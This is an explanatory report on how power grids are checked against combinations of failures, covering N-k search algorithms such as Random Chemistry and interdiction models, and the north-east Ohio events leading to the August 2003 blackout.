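# Blackout investigations and the limits of searching for worst-case combinations of failures

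## How a power grid is checked against failures

A power grid is the network of generators, transformers and high-voltage lines that carries electricity from power plants to customers. Parts of it fail all the time, such as when lightning hits a line or a boiler leak shuts down a generator. Customers usually notice nothing, because engineers have checked in advance that the rest of the grid can keep running without the lost part. Large blackouts tend to start when several parts fail in quick succession. Nobody can check every combination of failures, so researchers have written algorithms that search for the smallest combinations that would black out a large area. How useful a warning from such a search would be depends on how power moves through the grid and what control room operators can know.

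### Where the power goes, and what limits it

In an ordinary alternating-current grid, power flows from the generators to the users over every available path. Each path's share is inversely proportional to its impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current. Devices that can steer the flow exist, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes them as too expensive for general use. Operators influence the flows mostly by raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others. When a line drops out, the power it was carrying moves at once onto the remaining lines, in proportions that operators don't choose.

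Heat limits how much current a power line can carry. Current heats the metal, which stretches, and the line sags towards the ground. If it comes too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit, which engineers call a fault. Utilities therefore give each line a normal rating for routine use and often a higher emergency rating, which might let the conductor reach 100 °C instead of 90 °C for a limited time. These ratings depend on assumptions about the weather. Wind cools a line, so a utility that assumes a breeze will set a higher rating than one that assumes still air, and that rating may be too high on a still, hot afternoon.

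Voltage, loosely the electrical pressure on the grid, has to stay within a band. Motors run poorly and the grid can become unstable if it falls too low, and insulation breaks down if it rises too high. Voltage is held up by reactive power, the part of the power that builds the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers and does no useful work for the customer. Generators and banks of capacitors supply it. Reactive power does not travel far over heavily loaded lines, which also consume a lot of it, so a city that imports much of its electricity can run short just when its lines are carrying the most power. As voltage drops, the lines need more current to deliver the same power, which uses up still more reactive power. In the extreme case, voltage collapses.

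Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe and India. It falls when customers draw more than the generators produce and rises when they draw less. All the generators on one interconnected grid turn in step. A large enough disturbance can pull them out of step and break the grid into islands, each of which then has to balance its own generation and demand. The only quick remedy for an island with too little generation is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. Automatic devices can do this within moments when frequency or voltage drops past a set point. Operators can also order it by hand if they realise in time that it is needed.

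### Relays, and the trouble with zone 3

A protective relay is a device that measures current and voltage and opens the circuit breakers when the measurements look like a fault. It can do so in less than a tenth of a second, far faster than any person. On transmission lines the usual type is the distance relay, also called an impedance relay, which divides the voltage by the current:

Z = V / I

In a short circuit, the voltage falls and the current rises sharply, so Z drops. Z is lower when the fault is closer to the relay, so the relay uses Z to estimate the distance to the fault.

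Each relay monitors overlapping stretches of the grid, called zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and trips without delay. It stops short of the far end because the relay cannot reliably distinguish a fault just inside that end from one just beyond it. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits a second or two, so that it can clear a distant fault as a backup if the relay or breaker nearest to the fault fails to work.

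The long reach is a weakness. To detect a distant fault, zone 3 has to respond to values of Z that are not very low, and a line can reach such values with no fault anywhere. Take a 345-kilovolt line carrying 1,000 amperes. The voltage on each of its three conductors is about 199 kilovolts, so Z is about 199 ohms. Now suppose that neighbouring lines have dropped out, the current has doubled to 2,000 amperes and the voltage has sagged by a tenth. Z is now about 90 ohms. If zone 3 responds to anything under 100 ohms, the relay disconnects a line that had nothing wrong with it except a heavy load. (Real relays also take account of the angle between voltage and current, which this sum ignores, but the effect is the same in kind.)

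That matters because an overload alone takes time to trip a line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force cites an Ohio line that carried 160 to 180% of its normal rated load for 20 minutes before it tripped, which is long enough for someone to act. A zone 3 relay can cut that time to a second or two. The lost line's power then shifts to neighbouring lines, whose relays may respond in the same way. This is one route to a cascade, a sequence in which each failure causes further failures or makes them more likely. The relay is working as its owner set it, but an unsuitable setting that nobody notices until another disturbance exposes it is one form of what engineers call a hidden failure. FERC, the US energy regulator, later addressed this problem in its *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), which requires owners to set relays so that they still detect every fault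 but do not limit how much load a line can carry.

### N-1, N-1-1 and N-k

A contingency is the possible loss of one or more grid elements, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call a grid with N elements N-1 secure if it stays within its limits after losing any one of them. N-1 security was the central operating rule in North America in 2003. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the rules, told operators to run their areas so that "the most severe single contingency" would not cause cascading outages. Compliance was voluntary at the time, with no penalties.

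N-1 security describes the grid at a given moment, and any loss can end it. Once a line has gone out, a different loss may be the worst one, and the grid may no longer be able to withstand it. NERC's policy gave operators at most 30 minutes after a loss to bring the grid back within normal limits and make it able to survive the next-worst single contingency. During that time, operators could be following the policy even though one more failure could bring down the grid.

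Planners use N-1-1 to mean the loss of one element, then time to readjust, then the loss of a second. N-2 means the loss of two elements at once, and N-k means the loss of any k elements, together or in quick succession. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators held only a few areas to N-2, such as around a dense city or where two lines share towers and one lightning strike could disable both.

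The case for checking only single failures is strongest when failures are unrelated. If each of two lines is out of service for one hour in a thousand, and for unrelated reasons, both are out together for one hour in a million. But the reasons are often related. A storm hits a whole district, and a company that neglects the trees under one line has probably neglected them under the next. According to the Task Force's report, several contingencies in a single area are likely to be interdependent, and planning studies should have anticipated them.

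The number of cases to test grows rapidly with the number of parts that fail together. One computer model used in 2003 for the eastern North American grid had 55,000 lines and transformers and more than 6,000 generators. Testing the loss of each one separately would take about 61,000 cases, testing every pair about 1.9 billion, and testing every group of three about 38 trillion.

### A grid with three lines

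A grid can pass every N-1 test and still overload when two particular lines fail together. Suppose a city gets all the 900 megawatts (MW) it needs over three parallel lines, A, B and C. Lines A and B have equal impedance and C has twice as much, so C carries half as much power as each of the others. The emergency ratings are 1,000 MW each for A and B, and 500 MW for C.

| Lines out | Flow on A (MW) | Flow on B (MW) | Flow on C (MW) | Result |
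|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 360 | 360 | 180 | within ratings |
| A | – | 600 | 300 | within ratings |
| B | 600 | – | 300 | within ratings |
| C | 450 | 450 | – | within ratings |
| A and C | – | 900 | – | within ratings |
| B and C | 900 | – | – | within ratings |
| A and B | – | – | 900 | C at 180% of its rating |

Any single loss is harmless, as are two of the three double losses. But if A and B both fail, line C has to carry 900 MW, though it is rated for 500. It will soon sag into something or trip on its relay, and the city will lose power. A and B form a trigger set, a set of initial failures that starts a cascade. The set is minimal because neither failure would start a cascade alone.

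Now suppose that only A has failed. All flows are within ratings, but the city is one failure away from a blackout, because losing B would put 900 MW on C. Under the 2003 rule, the operators have half an hour to reduce imports to 500 MW, either by starting 400 MW of generation inside the city or, failing that, by disconnecting 400 MW of customers. If C had failed first, they would not have needed to do anything, since A and B can each carry the full load alone.

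The answer also depends on the day's demand. On a mild evening when the city needs only 450 MW, line C can carry everything, so a search using that evening's figures would correctly find no dangerous pair.

### From the meter to the operator

Nobody can do these sums by hand for a real grid, so control rooms use a series of tools. First, telemetry instruments at substations and power plants send breaker positions, voltages and flows to the control centre, typically every few seconds but in some systems every few minutes. These readings are noisy and incomplete, so software called a state estimator fits them to a mathematical model of the network to compute the voltage at each substation and the flow on each line.

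Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. It removes elements from the model, usually one at a time, and lists the overloads and low voltages that would follow. Testing or ranking many contingencies this way is called contingency screening, and the search algorithms extend it to combinations. Alarms, by contrast, flag changes that have already happened, such as a breaker opening or a flow passing its limit. In the three-line example, operators would learn from an alarm that A is out, but they would need contingency analysis to learn that B has become critical.

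Somebody then has to act, by shifting generation, calling a neighbouring utility or shedding load. In 2003, about 140 control areas in North America balanced generation and demand and operated the grid day to day, while 18 reliability coordinators oversaw wider regions.

An error early in the chain can make the later results wrong. In the city example, suppose A is out of service but still switched on in the computer model. Contingency analysis would then show that losing B puts 600 MW on A and 300 MW on C. Both figures are within ratings, so the software flags nothing, even though losing B would black out the city. Sometimes the measured flows disagree so badly with the model that the state estimator cannot reach a solution, which reveals the mistake. That is better than a false all-clear, but it leaves the operators without contingency analysis until somebody finds the wrong entry.

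The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that some control areas did not use a state estimator and many did not run contingency analysis in real time. Others ran it only on demand, after an event someone judged significant.

### Two blackouts and a question

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit the Midwestern and Northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that the affected area had 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. On 4 November 2006, a disturbance that began in northern Germany split the continental European grid into three islands and disrupted supply to more than 15 million households, according to grid operators' interim findings reported in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

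If engineers had searched for dangerous combinations of failures before each of these events, using the models and data they had at the time, would they have gotten a warning that somebody could use? People who want to test large populations of interacting AI agents before deployment face a similar question, but the grid has the advantage of a detailed official record of what went wrong.

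## Searching for the combinations that start a cascade

At one second per simulation, a computer would need about 59 years to test the 1.9 billion pairs of outages in the 2003 grid model described earlier, and about 1.2 million years to test the groups of three. (These times are this report's own calculations.) A thousand computers could test the pairs in about three weeks, but the grid's loads and flows would have changed long before they finished. The groups of three would still take more than a thousand years.

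Almost all of that effort would go to testing harmless cases. In *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, Eppstein and Hines (2012) searched a model of the Polish grid and found that only about one pair of failures in 12,500 started a large cascade. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the computation each test needs or to skip most of the tests.

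### Quick estimates of where the power goes

Most of the shortcuts rely on a simplified description of power flow called the direct-current or DC model. The grid in it still runs on alternating current; the name comes from the form of the equations. Each bus, meaning a connection point such as a substation, has a phase angle θ, which measures how far its voltage wave runs ahead of or behind a reference. The flow from bus i to bus j is

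fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the reactance of the line, usually the main part of its impedance. The full equations contain the sine of the angle difference, which is nearly equal to the difference itself when the angles are close. On a badly stressed grid they may not be close. Bienstock and Verma (2009), in *The N-K Problem in Power Grids*, concede that the model is then arguably invalid, and use it anyway because the exact equations make a search through combinations much harder. The DC model also leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it cannot show a voltage collapse.

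The model is linear, so when a line fails, the extra flow on each other line is a fixed fraction of what the failed line was carrying. Engineers call this fraction a line outage distribution factor. In the three-line city described earlier, line A carried 360 MW, and its loss raised the flow on C from 180 to 300 MW, so the factor from A to C is 120/360, or one third. The factors depend on the layout of the network, not on the day's loads, so a program can compute them once and then estimate the effect of any single outage by multiplication.

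Pairs need more care. Adding up the separate effects of losing A and losing B gives 180 + 120 + 120 = 420 MW on line C, comfortably within its rating of 500 MW. The true figure is 900. Two thirds of A's power would normally move to B, but B has failed too, so that power has to move on again. Let F(A) and F(B) be the total power that each failed line passes on, including what it receives from the other:

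F(A) = 360 + ⅔ F(B)

F(B) = 360 + ⅔ F(A)

Both come to 1,080 MW. A third of each is added to C, which gives 180 + 360 + 360 = 900 MW, as it should. The calculation is still very fast, but it has no solution if the two outages split the grid into separate islands, because some of the power then has no path to follow.

Screening programs often condense the flows after an outage into a single number, a performance index. A typical one is

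PI = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ / Lᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the new flow on line i, Lᵢ is its limit and wᵢ is a weight. Squaring makes the heavily loaded lines count for more. Engineers can then simulate only the cases with a high index.

Eppstein and Hines tested these shortcuts on their Polish model, using a list of 336 pairs that start large cascades in simulation. The distribution factors flagged 186,428 of the 4.2 million pairs as causing an overload somewhere. Only 220 of those started a large cascade, and the method missed the other 116 dangerous pairs because they split the grid. The performance index did no better. A lenient cut-off removed 91% of all pairs and lost 4% of the dangerous ones. A stricter cut-off shortened the list about a thousandfold but lost 42% of the dangerous ones. An overload is a poor proxy for a cascade because many overloads end after one or two further outages with little loss of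 supply.

Soltan and Zussman, in *Quantifying the Effect of k-line Failures in Power Grids*, extend the distribution factors to any number of simultaneous line failures. They also define a "disturbance value", the sum of the squared flow changes on the surviving lines, each weighted by the line's reactance. The time needed to compute it depends on the number of failed lines, not on the size of the grid. On a standard test network with 118 buses and 186 lines, they processed all 1,055,240 triples in under a minute. About 4% of the triples they could rank had a high value, which would leave far fewer cases to simulate. However, 159,591 triples split the network and could not be ranked. The measure also does not account for line ratings, so a large shift of power onto lines with ample spare capacity scores as high as the same shift onto lines near their limits.

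### Proving that most pairs are harmless

A ranking may place a dangerous pair of failures below the cut-off. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013), in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, instead discard a pair only when they can prove that it causes no overloads.

Suppose losing line α alone changes the flow on line x by Δα, and losing line β alone changes it by Δβ. Losing both changes it by Δα + Δβ plus an interference term, like the power that bounced between A and B above. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn calculate an upper limit for that term. If the worst possible total fits within the spare capacity of every line, the pair is safe and the program can drop it without calculating the flows. The program drops most pairs quickly, because lines that are far apart hardly affect each other. It then uses the remaining pairs to tighten the limits and repeats the test.

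On a larger version of the Polish grid, one pass cut 5,341,546 pairs of lines to 17,928, and four passes cut them to 5,750. Direct calculation showed that 524 of the remaining pairs caused an overload. The rest were false alarms, but 5,750 pairs are few enough to check in full.

The guarantee covers only overloads caused by pairs of outages in the DC model, and the line results ignore outages that split the grid. It also holds for only one set of loads at a time. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn ran a similar test on pairs of generators and found 89 dangerous ones out of 20,706. When they raised load and generation by 5%, the number rose to 1,473, and at 10% it reached 5,492. Most of these pairs overloaded the same line, which was already close to its limit. So a guarantee computed in the morning may not hold for the afternoon's loads if even one line has come close to its limit.

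### A game between an attacker and a grid operator

Another family of methods looks directly for the worst combination by treating the search as a game. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick developed an early version for power grids, and Donde and colleagues, then Bienstock and Verma, developed related methods. An imaginary attacker removes k lines to cause as much load shedding as possible. A defender, representing the grid operator, then rearranges generation to shed as little load as possible. The attacker is a way to define the worst case and need not represent a saboteur.

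In symbols, with xᵢⱼ = 1 if the attacker removes the line between buses i and j and 0 otherwise, the attacker solves

maximise D(x), subject to Σ xᵢⱼ = k

Here D(x) is the answer to the defender's own problem, which is to minimise Σ sᵢ, the total load shed at all buses, under these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| gᵢ − dᵢ + sᵢ = net flow out of bus i | generation, demand dᵢ and shed load balance at every bus |
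| pᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) | power follows the DC model, and removed lines carry none |
| −tᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢⱼ) ≤ pᵢⱼ ≤ tᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢⱼ) | no line exceeds its rating tᵢⱼ |
| 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ maximum output at i | generators stay within their capacity |
| 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ dᵢ | nobody can shed more load than there is |

(The earlier DC formula wrote bᵢⱼ as 1/xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ meant reactance.) Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. In the three-line city with k = 2, the attacker removes A and B. The defender can still bring in 500 MW over line C and has to shed 400 MW. Removing any other pair causes no shedding.

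Bienstock and Verma look for the smallest attack that leaves the defender unable to serve a chosen share of demand, rather than the most damaging attack on a fixed number of lines, k. They do this because damage can jump as k grows. The worst pair might cut off 5% of demand and the worst triple 50%, so a planner who fixed k at 2 would be reassured about a fragile grid. They concentrate on attacks of two to five lines. Larger attacks are often easier to find because many of them work, but it is harder to believe that eight unrelated lines would fail at once.

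Standard software cannot solve the nested problem directly, so researchers often use cutting planes, which are constraints added one at a time. In *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026) start with a random attack and solve the defender's problem for it. They then add a constraint to the attacker's problem that caps the damage from any attack at the load shed in that solution plus the power flowing in it on the lines the attack would remove. Solving the attacker's problem under all the caps so far gives a new attack to try and a ceiling on the damage. The program stops when the best attack found comes within 1% of the ceiling. Chio and colleagues use a heuristic version of these caps for speed, so the result is a strong candidate for the worst case but isn't proven to be the worst.

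A faster but looser method divides the network's buses into two groups. The grid cannot serve more load than the sum of the demand in the first group, the generation in the second, and the capacity of the lines still joining them. An optimiser can look for the fewest lines whose removal pushes that sum below a chosen level. Real power flows may be unable to use all that capacity, so the answer may include more lines than an attacker would need, as Bienstock and Verma point out.

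The problem can be solved because the model simplifies the defender's task. The DC equations make the inner problem linear. With the full alternating-current equations, the inner problem alone is NP-hard, according to *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems* (2017), so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The model also assumes that the defender knows the whole state of the grid, chooses the best response and carries it out before anything else can fail.

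The last assumption strongly affects the result. In the city example, the defender sheds exactly 400 MW and keeps line C running at its limit. But C is carrying 900 MW when A and B go out, and its relay may trip before the defender sheds any load, in which case the city loses all 900 MW. Chio and colleagues added this step to the game: after the attacker's k outages, every line over its rating trips, and only then does the defender act. They compared the two versions on 18 test grids of 14 to 4,661 buses. In the runs that finished, the worst case was on average 60.8% larger with the automatic trips than without, and 135.6% larger under heavy load. The difference was greatest for attacks on a single line. Their model includes only one round of trips, but the method would also work with a more detailed simulator, as long as it always produces the same result for the same outages.

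In another version of the problem, Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems*, let the attacker remove only components that are near or connected to one another, which comes closer to the damage from a storm. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024) seeks the outages that do the most damage on average over a sample of scenarios. Either change may help a planner who doesn't expect a perfectly informed saboteur. Neither version simulates the cascade, so Sundar, Vallem and colleagues (2019), in *N-k Failure Analysis Algorithm for Identification of Extreme Events*, propose using such a model only to pick cases for detailed simulation. In their tests on a 300-bus grid, the model sometimes picked the wrong cases.

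### Random Chemistry

Optimisers return a few very bad combinations. Eppstein and Hines instead wanted a large sample of trigger sets, so that planners could see which parts of the grid recur in them. Their Random Chemistry algorithm gets its name from a thought experiment by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who imagined finding a few molecules that react together by testing random mixtures and repeatedly halving any that reacted.

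The algorithm starts with a set of failures much larger than the combinations it is looking for. It removes 80 random branches (lines or transformers) at once and simulates the result. If there is no large cascade, it tries another 80, up to 20 times, and then doubles the number. One simulation with 80 outages covers 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, so a set that starts a large cascade is not hard to find.

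Next, the algorithm shrinks the set. It draws 40 of the 80 outages at random and simulates them. If they still cause the cascade, it keeps them; otherwise it draws a different 40. It repeats this for sets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5, and abandons the run if 20 draws at any size all fail to start a cascade. A random draw of 40 from 80 has about a one in four chance of including both outages in a dangerous pair, but less than a 3% chance of including all the outages in a dangerous group of five. This is one reason why the method finds small sets more easily than large ones.

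In the last step, pruning, the algorithm removes one outage at a time and tests whether the cascade still occurs. It stops when no smaller subset of the remaining outages would start the cascade. These remaining outages are a minimal trigger set. A run takes 48 simulations on average, and about two in three runs succeed.

Eppstein and Hines searched for these combinations in a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak in 2004, with 2,896 branches and 24,600 MW of load. They counted a cascade as large if it cut off at least 10% of the buses from the biggest remaining island. After 735,500 successful runs, they had found 148,243 different minimal trigger sets.

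| Branches in the set | Sets found | Simulations per find, Random Chemistry | Simulations per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | about 151 | about 12,476 |
| 3 | 25,059 | about 251 | about 150,000 |
| 4 | 95,677 | about 471 | no estimate |
| 5 | 27,171 | about 1,884 | no estimate |

The list of pairs is probably complete, since more than 700,000 further runs produced no new one. The list of triples is nearly complete, with an estimated 26,900 in total. The list of larger sets is far from complete, and most of those the algorithm found towards the end were still new.

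For pairs alone, the method's advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. Finding the last new pair took up to 2.7 million simulations, by the averages that Eppstein and Hines report. Testing every pair would take 4.2 million and would be certain to find every pair that starts a cascade. The method is much more valuable for triples, because this grid has about 4 billion of them.

A list of 148,243 combinations is too long to act on, but a few branches account for a large share of it. One branch appeared in 112 of the 336 dangerous pairs (33%), and only 192 branches appeared in any pair. An owner might reasonably start by upgrading that branch or checking its relays. Choosing where to start is harder with larger sets, because no branch appeared in more than 17% of the triples or 6% of the groups of four.

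Ignoring branches that carry little power would save time but miss dangerous combinations. If Eppstein and Hines had dropped every branch carrying under 50 MW, they would have missed 12% of the dangerous pairs, 49% of the triples, 62% of the groups of four and 83% of the groups of five. A small line can matter a lot when a big one nearby has failed. They also compared the 336 dangerous pairs with 336 harmless pairs that carried similar amounts of power. The lines in the dangerous pairs tended to be closer together, but the two groups overlapped too much for distance to replace simulation.

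How well these results apply to an actual grid depends on the assumptions. The search treats all outages as simultaneous, although five outages could occur in 120 different orders with any amount of time between them. It removes only branches, not generators. Eppstein and Hines made the starting grid N-1 secure by raising the limits on 12 branches, so their results don't cover a grid that has lost that security without anyone noticing. Failthe DC model, failures spread only through overloads, and a branch trips after five seconds at 150% of its limit. The overloaded Ohio line mentioned earlier lasted 20 minutes, but the simulation doesn't include operators using such time to reduce the load. The list of combinations also has no probabilities, so two lines on the same towers count the same as two unrelated lines.

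The method scales to large grid models. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, ran it on a synthetic model of the western United States with 12,706 branches. The median time to find a trigger set of up to four branches was 134 seconds. They also found that starting with 96 outages worked better than the 320 used in earlier work on the same model, even though over 97% of the initial sets then caused no cascade. Simulations without a cascade finish quickly, so these failed starts added little time. Another algorithm, SIGHT, needed fewer simulations to find each trigger set but took longer overall, because more of its simulations ended in a cascade.

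Clarfeld and Eppstein also correct the earlier study on two points. Repeated runs of Random Chemistry give a biased sample of sets of a given size, although the 2012 paper claims the sample is unbiased. On the western model, the most common branch appears in 30.3% of all dangerous pairs but in only 20.4% of those the method found, so the method understates how much the worst branches matter. Adding outages to a dangerous set usually leaves it dangerous, but the shrinking step assumes that it always does. An extra outage can sometimes isolate the disturbance and prevent the cascade, and the algorithm then discards a set that contained a real trigger.

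### Searches that learn

More recent methods train a model on past simulations and use it to choose which combinations to test fully. Like a ranking, a learned model may be fast and still miss the case that matters. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) tries to combine the speed of machine learning with the guarantees of exact methods by using neural networks whose output is a convex function of the input.

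Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, generate the combinations directly instead of ranking them. They run full alternating-current calculations for many operating states, both with no outage and with each single outage in turn, and train a neural network on the results to predict how severe an outage will be. They use that network to pick out the combinations that look severe from a large random pool, and run the full calculation on those. Finally, they train a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, to produce similar combinations when given the present state of the grid. In use, the model generates perhaps 200 combinations, and each one is checked with the full calculation.

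The main advance is taking the present state as an input, because the number of dangerous pairs can change quickly with load. The method is also fast once trained. On a 39-bus grid with six outages, checking every combination took 197 minutes, while generating and checking a short list took about half a second. On a 118-bus grid, the 50 worst combinations that the model proposed had an average severity of about 430 on the study's scale, compared with about 250 for random choice.

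The method guarantees only that, with enough proposals, the operator will very probably see at least one severe combination. If each proposal has at least a probability p of being severe, the chance that B independent proposals are all harmless is at most (1 − p)ᴮ. For p = 5%, 90 proposals bring that chance below 1%. The list may still omit the combination that happens next week. The value of p comes from earlier test states, so the guarantee may fail on a day unlike any of them. The paper also contains a theorem that nearly all the proposals will be severe with high probability, but the proof misapplies the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality that limits how far the number of severe proposals is likely to fall below its expected value. The proof uses the bound as though it applied to the total number of proposals.

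Mai and colleagues also leave out every combination that splits the grid, as about a third of the dangerous pairs in the Polish model did. They measure severity by adding the largest change in flow to the largest voltage deviation right after the outages, and they don't simulate what fails next. Random Chemistry does simulate the cascade, though crudely, but it works from a single fixed state. A search that followed the cascade and also varied the starting state, on a grid of realistic size, would be a clear improvement.

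### Five conditions for a usable warning

A search could have given a usable warning of a particular blackout only if five conditions held. These conditions were devised for this report and are not a standard test in power engineering.

1. The event is in the event set, which is the list of failures that the search may combine. A search over lines alone cannot return a trigger that includes a generator. An exact match isn't always necessary, because a different trigger may expose the same weak line, and strengthening that line would help against both.

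2. The starting state is right. The loads, flows, voltages, outages and settings in the model have to be close enough to the real ones that the same combination is dangerous in both. For a planning study done months ahead, this means that somebody had to think of testing a day like the one that came.

3. The simulator spreads failure as the grid does. It need not reproduce every trip in order. It does need the mechanism that carried the actual cascade, whether that was overload, low voltage or a relay with an unsuitable setting.

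4. The search reaches the set. With pairs, a complete check is often possible. With four or five failures, the search covers only a sample, and the fact that a combination is missing from the results is weak evidence that it is safe.

5. Someone can act on the result. The warning has to reach a person with the authority to change something, early enough to change it, and it has to stand out from the other warnings. It also has to point to a remedy, such as trimming trees, resetting a relay, starting a generator or shedding load in a particular place.

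## Ohio, 14 August 2003: a known weakness and a control room without alarms

In May 2003, engineers from American Electric Power (AEP), a large Midwestern utility, told the neighbouring utility FirstEnergy that any of nine pairs of failures would probably cause a voltage collapse across north-east Ohio. A blackout did start there twelve weeks later, but from a different sequence of failures, so the case is a good test of how useful such warnings are.

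### A region short of its own power

The Cleveland-Akron area drew 6,715 MW that afternoon, and power plants inside the area produced about 3,000 MW. Transmission lines brought in the rest, about 3,900 MW including losses. Imports can replace missing megawatts but are a poor substitute for local reactive power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that neighbouring areas, and even FirstEnergy's own plants in the Ohio Valley, had plenty of spare reactive power that day, but it could not reach Cleveland.

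The weather was hot but not unusual. FirstEnergy's Ohio system peaked at 12,165 MW, well below its record of about 13,300 MW. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant and the Eastlake 4 generator, which normally supported Cleveland, were already out of service. FirstEnergy had also taken four or five capacitor banks out for routine inspection, which utilities normally do in seasons of lower demand. It did not tell its neighbours, because it had never classed the banks as critical.

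### From Eastlake 5 to the cascade

At 13:31, the 597 MW Eastlake 5 generator on the shore of Lake Erie shut down. Its operator had been trying to raise its reactive output to support the sagging voltage, and the unit's protection disconnected it when that output passed its limit. The area lost one of its main sources of voltage support. The grid was still N-1 secure, but FirstEnergy had to import more power and had no reserve generation left in the area.

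Shortly after 14:14, the software that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. By 14:54, both servers that had run it were down. The operators did not know this, and they missed most of what happened next. Between 15:05 and 16:06, FirstEnergy lost four important 345-kilovolt lines.

| Time of final trip | Line | Load when it tripped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% of normal and emergency rating | contact with a tree |
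| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% of normal and emergency rating | contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% of emergency rating | contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | above 120% of FirstEnergy's rating | relay action without a fault |

Each loss pushed power onto the lines that remained. When Hanna-Juniper failed, the estimated load on Star-South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, which was still within its emergency rating. When Star-South Canton failed, a lot of the power moved to the 138-kilovolt network that supplies Akron and Cleveland. Sixteen lines in that network failed, starting at 15:39. Some sagged into trees or local distribution lines, and five opened when a circuit breaker failed at a substation in Akron. Customers using about 600 MW lost power.

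Unlike the other three 345-kilovolt lines, Sammis-Star tripped without anything touching it. Just before it tripped, the current was about 120% of FirstEnergy's rating and the voltage at the Star substation was about 91% of normal. Dividing that voltage by that current gives about 69 ohms, compared with 91 ohms at normal voltage and rated current. The relay treated the low value as a short circuit and disconnected the line. This is the weakness of distance relays described in the first section.

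The loss of Sammis-Star closed the 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the east of the state. Power shifted abruptly onto lines in neighbouring areas. Zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays that owners had set to work like them, tripped many of those lines. As routes through Ohio and Michigan closed, power surged the other way round Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. More relays cut those lines, and the north-east became an electrical island with too little generation, then broke into smaller islands. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

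Once Sammis-Star had gone, nobody could have stopped the cascade by hand. A warning could only have helped before then.

### Trees as a common cause

The first three lines failed while their loads were within their emergency ratings, and Harding-Chamberlin was carrying less than half of its rating. A simulator that trips lines only when they overload, like the one used for the Polish grid, would have left all three in service. A search with such a simulator could have found the danger only by including the three lines in the initial set of failures.

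The physical evidence of tree contact is good. Where Harding-Chamberlin failed, the conductor hung 14.2 metres above the ground. Investigators found the remains of a tree there that had stood at least 12.8 metres tall, with part of it missing and burn marks on the trunk. At Hanna-Juniper, FirstEnergy's own tree-trimming crew was working a few spans away and saw the line touch a tree. Star-South Canton had touched a tree and automatically reconnected three times before it stayed out of service. Each contact burned back the branches a little, which allowed the line to stay in service a while longer.

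If each of these lines hit a tree once every three years, independently of the others, all three would fail within the same hour about once in two billion years. FirstEnergy's records would have made the combination look even less likely, because since the start of 2001 none of the three lines had had a sustained outage known to be caused by a tree.

But the failures had a common cause. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into space that should have been clear under all three lines, and trees are near their tallest in late summer. The wind near Akron dropped from about 5 knots at 14:00 to 2 knots at 15:00, so the lines lost cooling at the same time. FirstEnergy had assumed nearly 4 knots when it calculated emergency ratings for many of its lines. Each failure added current to the next line and made it sag further. The Task Force puts most of the blame on the trees and little on the sagging, because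 all three lines were operating within their specified limits.

FirstEnergy's maintenance was ordinary for the time. The company trimmed trees every five years, as many utilities did, and flew over its lines twice a year. The spring 2003 flights found fewer problems than those of the previous two years, probably because the distance between a tree and the line above it is hard to judge from the air. Still, planners had reason to suspect that trees could disable several lines. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the industry body's final report, identifies contact with trees as one of the factors the 2003 blackout shared with earlier large ones.

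A search for dangerous combinations of failures can't detect an overgrown tree, but it could have shown that losing these three lines together was dangerous. That would have been a reason to inspect them from the ground.

### What earlier studies had found

Cleveland had had voltage problems for nearly a decade before the blackout. In June 1994, with three generators out for maintenance, one of FirstEnergy's predecessors disconnected customers to prevent a voltage collapse. Operators then worked to strict voltage limits until about 1998, when FirstEnergy relaxed them. By 2003 it accepted voltages as low as 90% of the nominal level in normal operation, while most of its neighbours required at least 95%.

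In summer 2002, a transformer at AEP's South Canton substation, which fed FirstEnergy's Star line, was badly overloaded on eleven days. AEP calculated that this used up 30% of the transformer's remaining life. The overloads led AEP to model the loss of the transformer, and it found that this would cause low voltages and overloads on both companies' systems, especially if something else failed too. AEP told FirstEnergy about these findings in January 2003.

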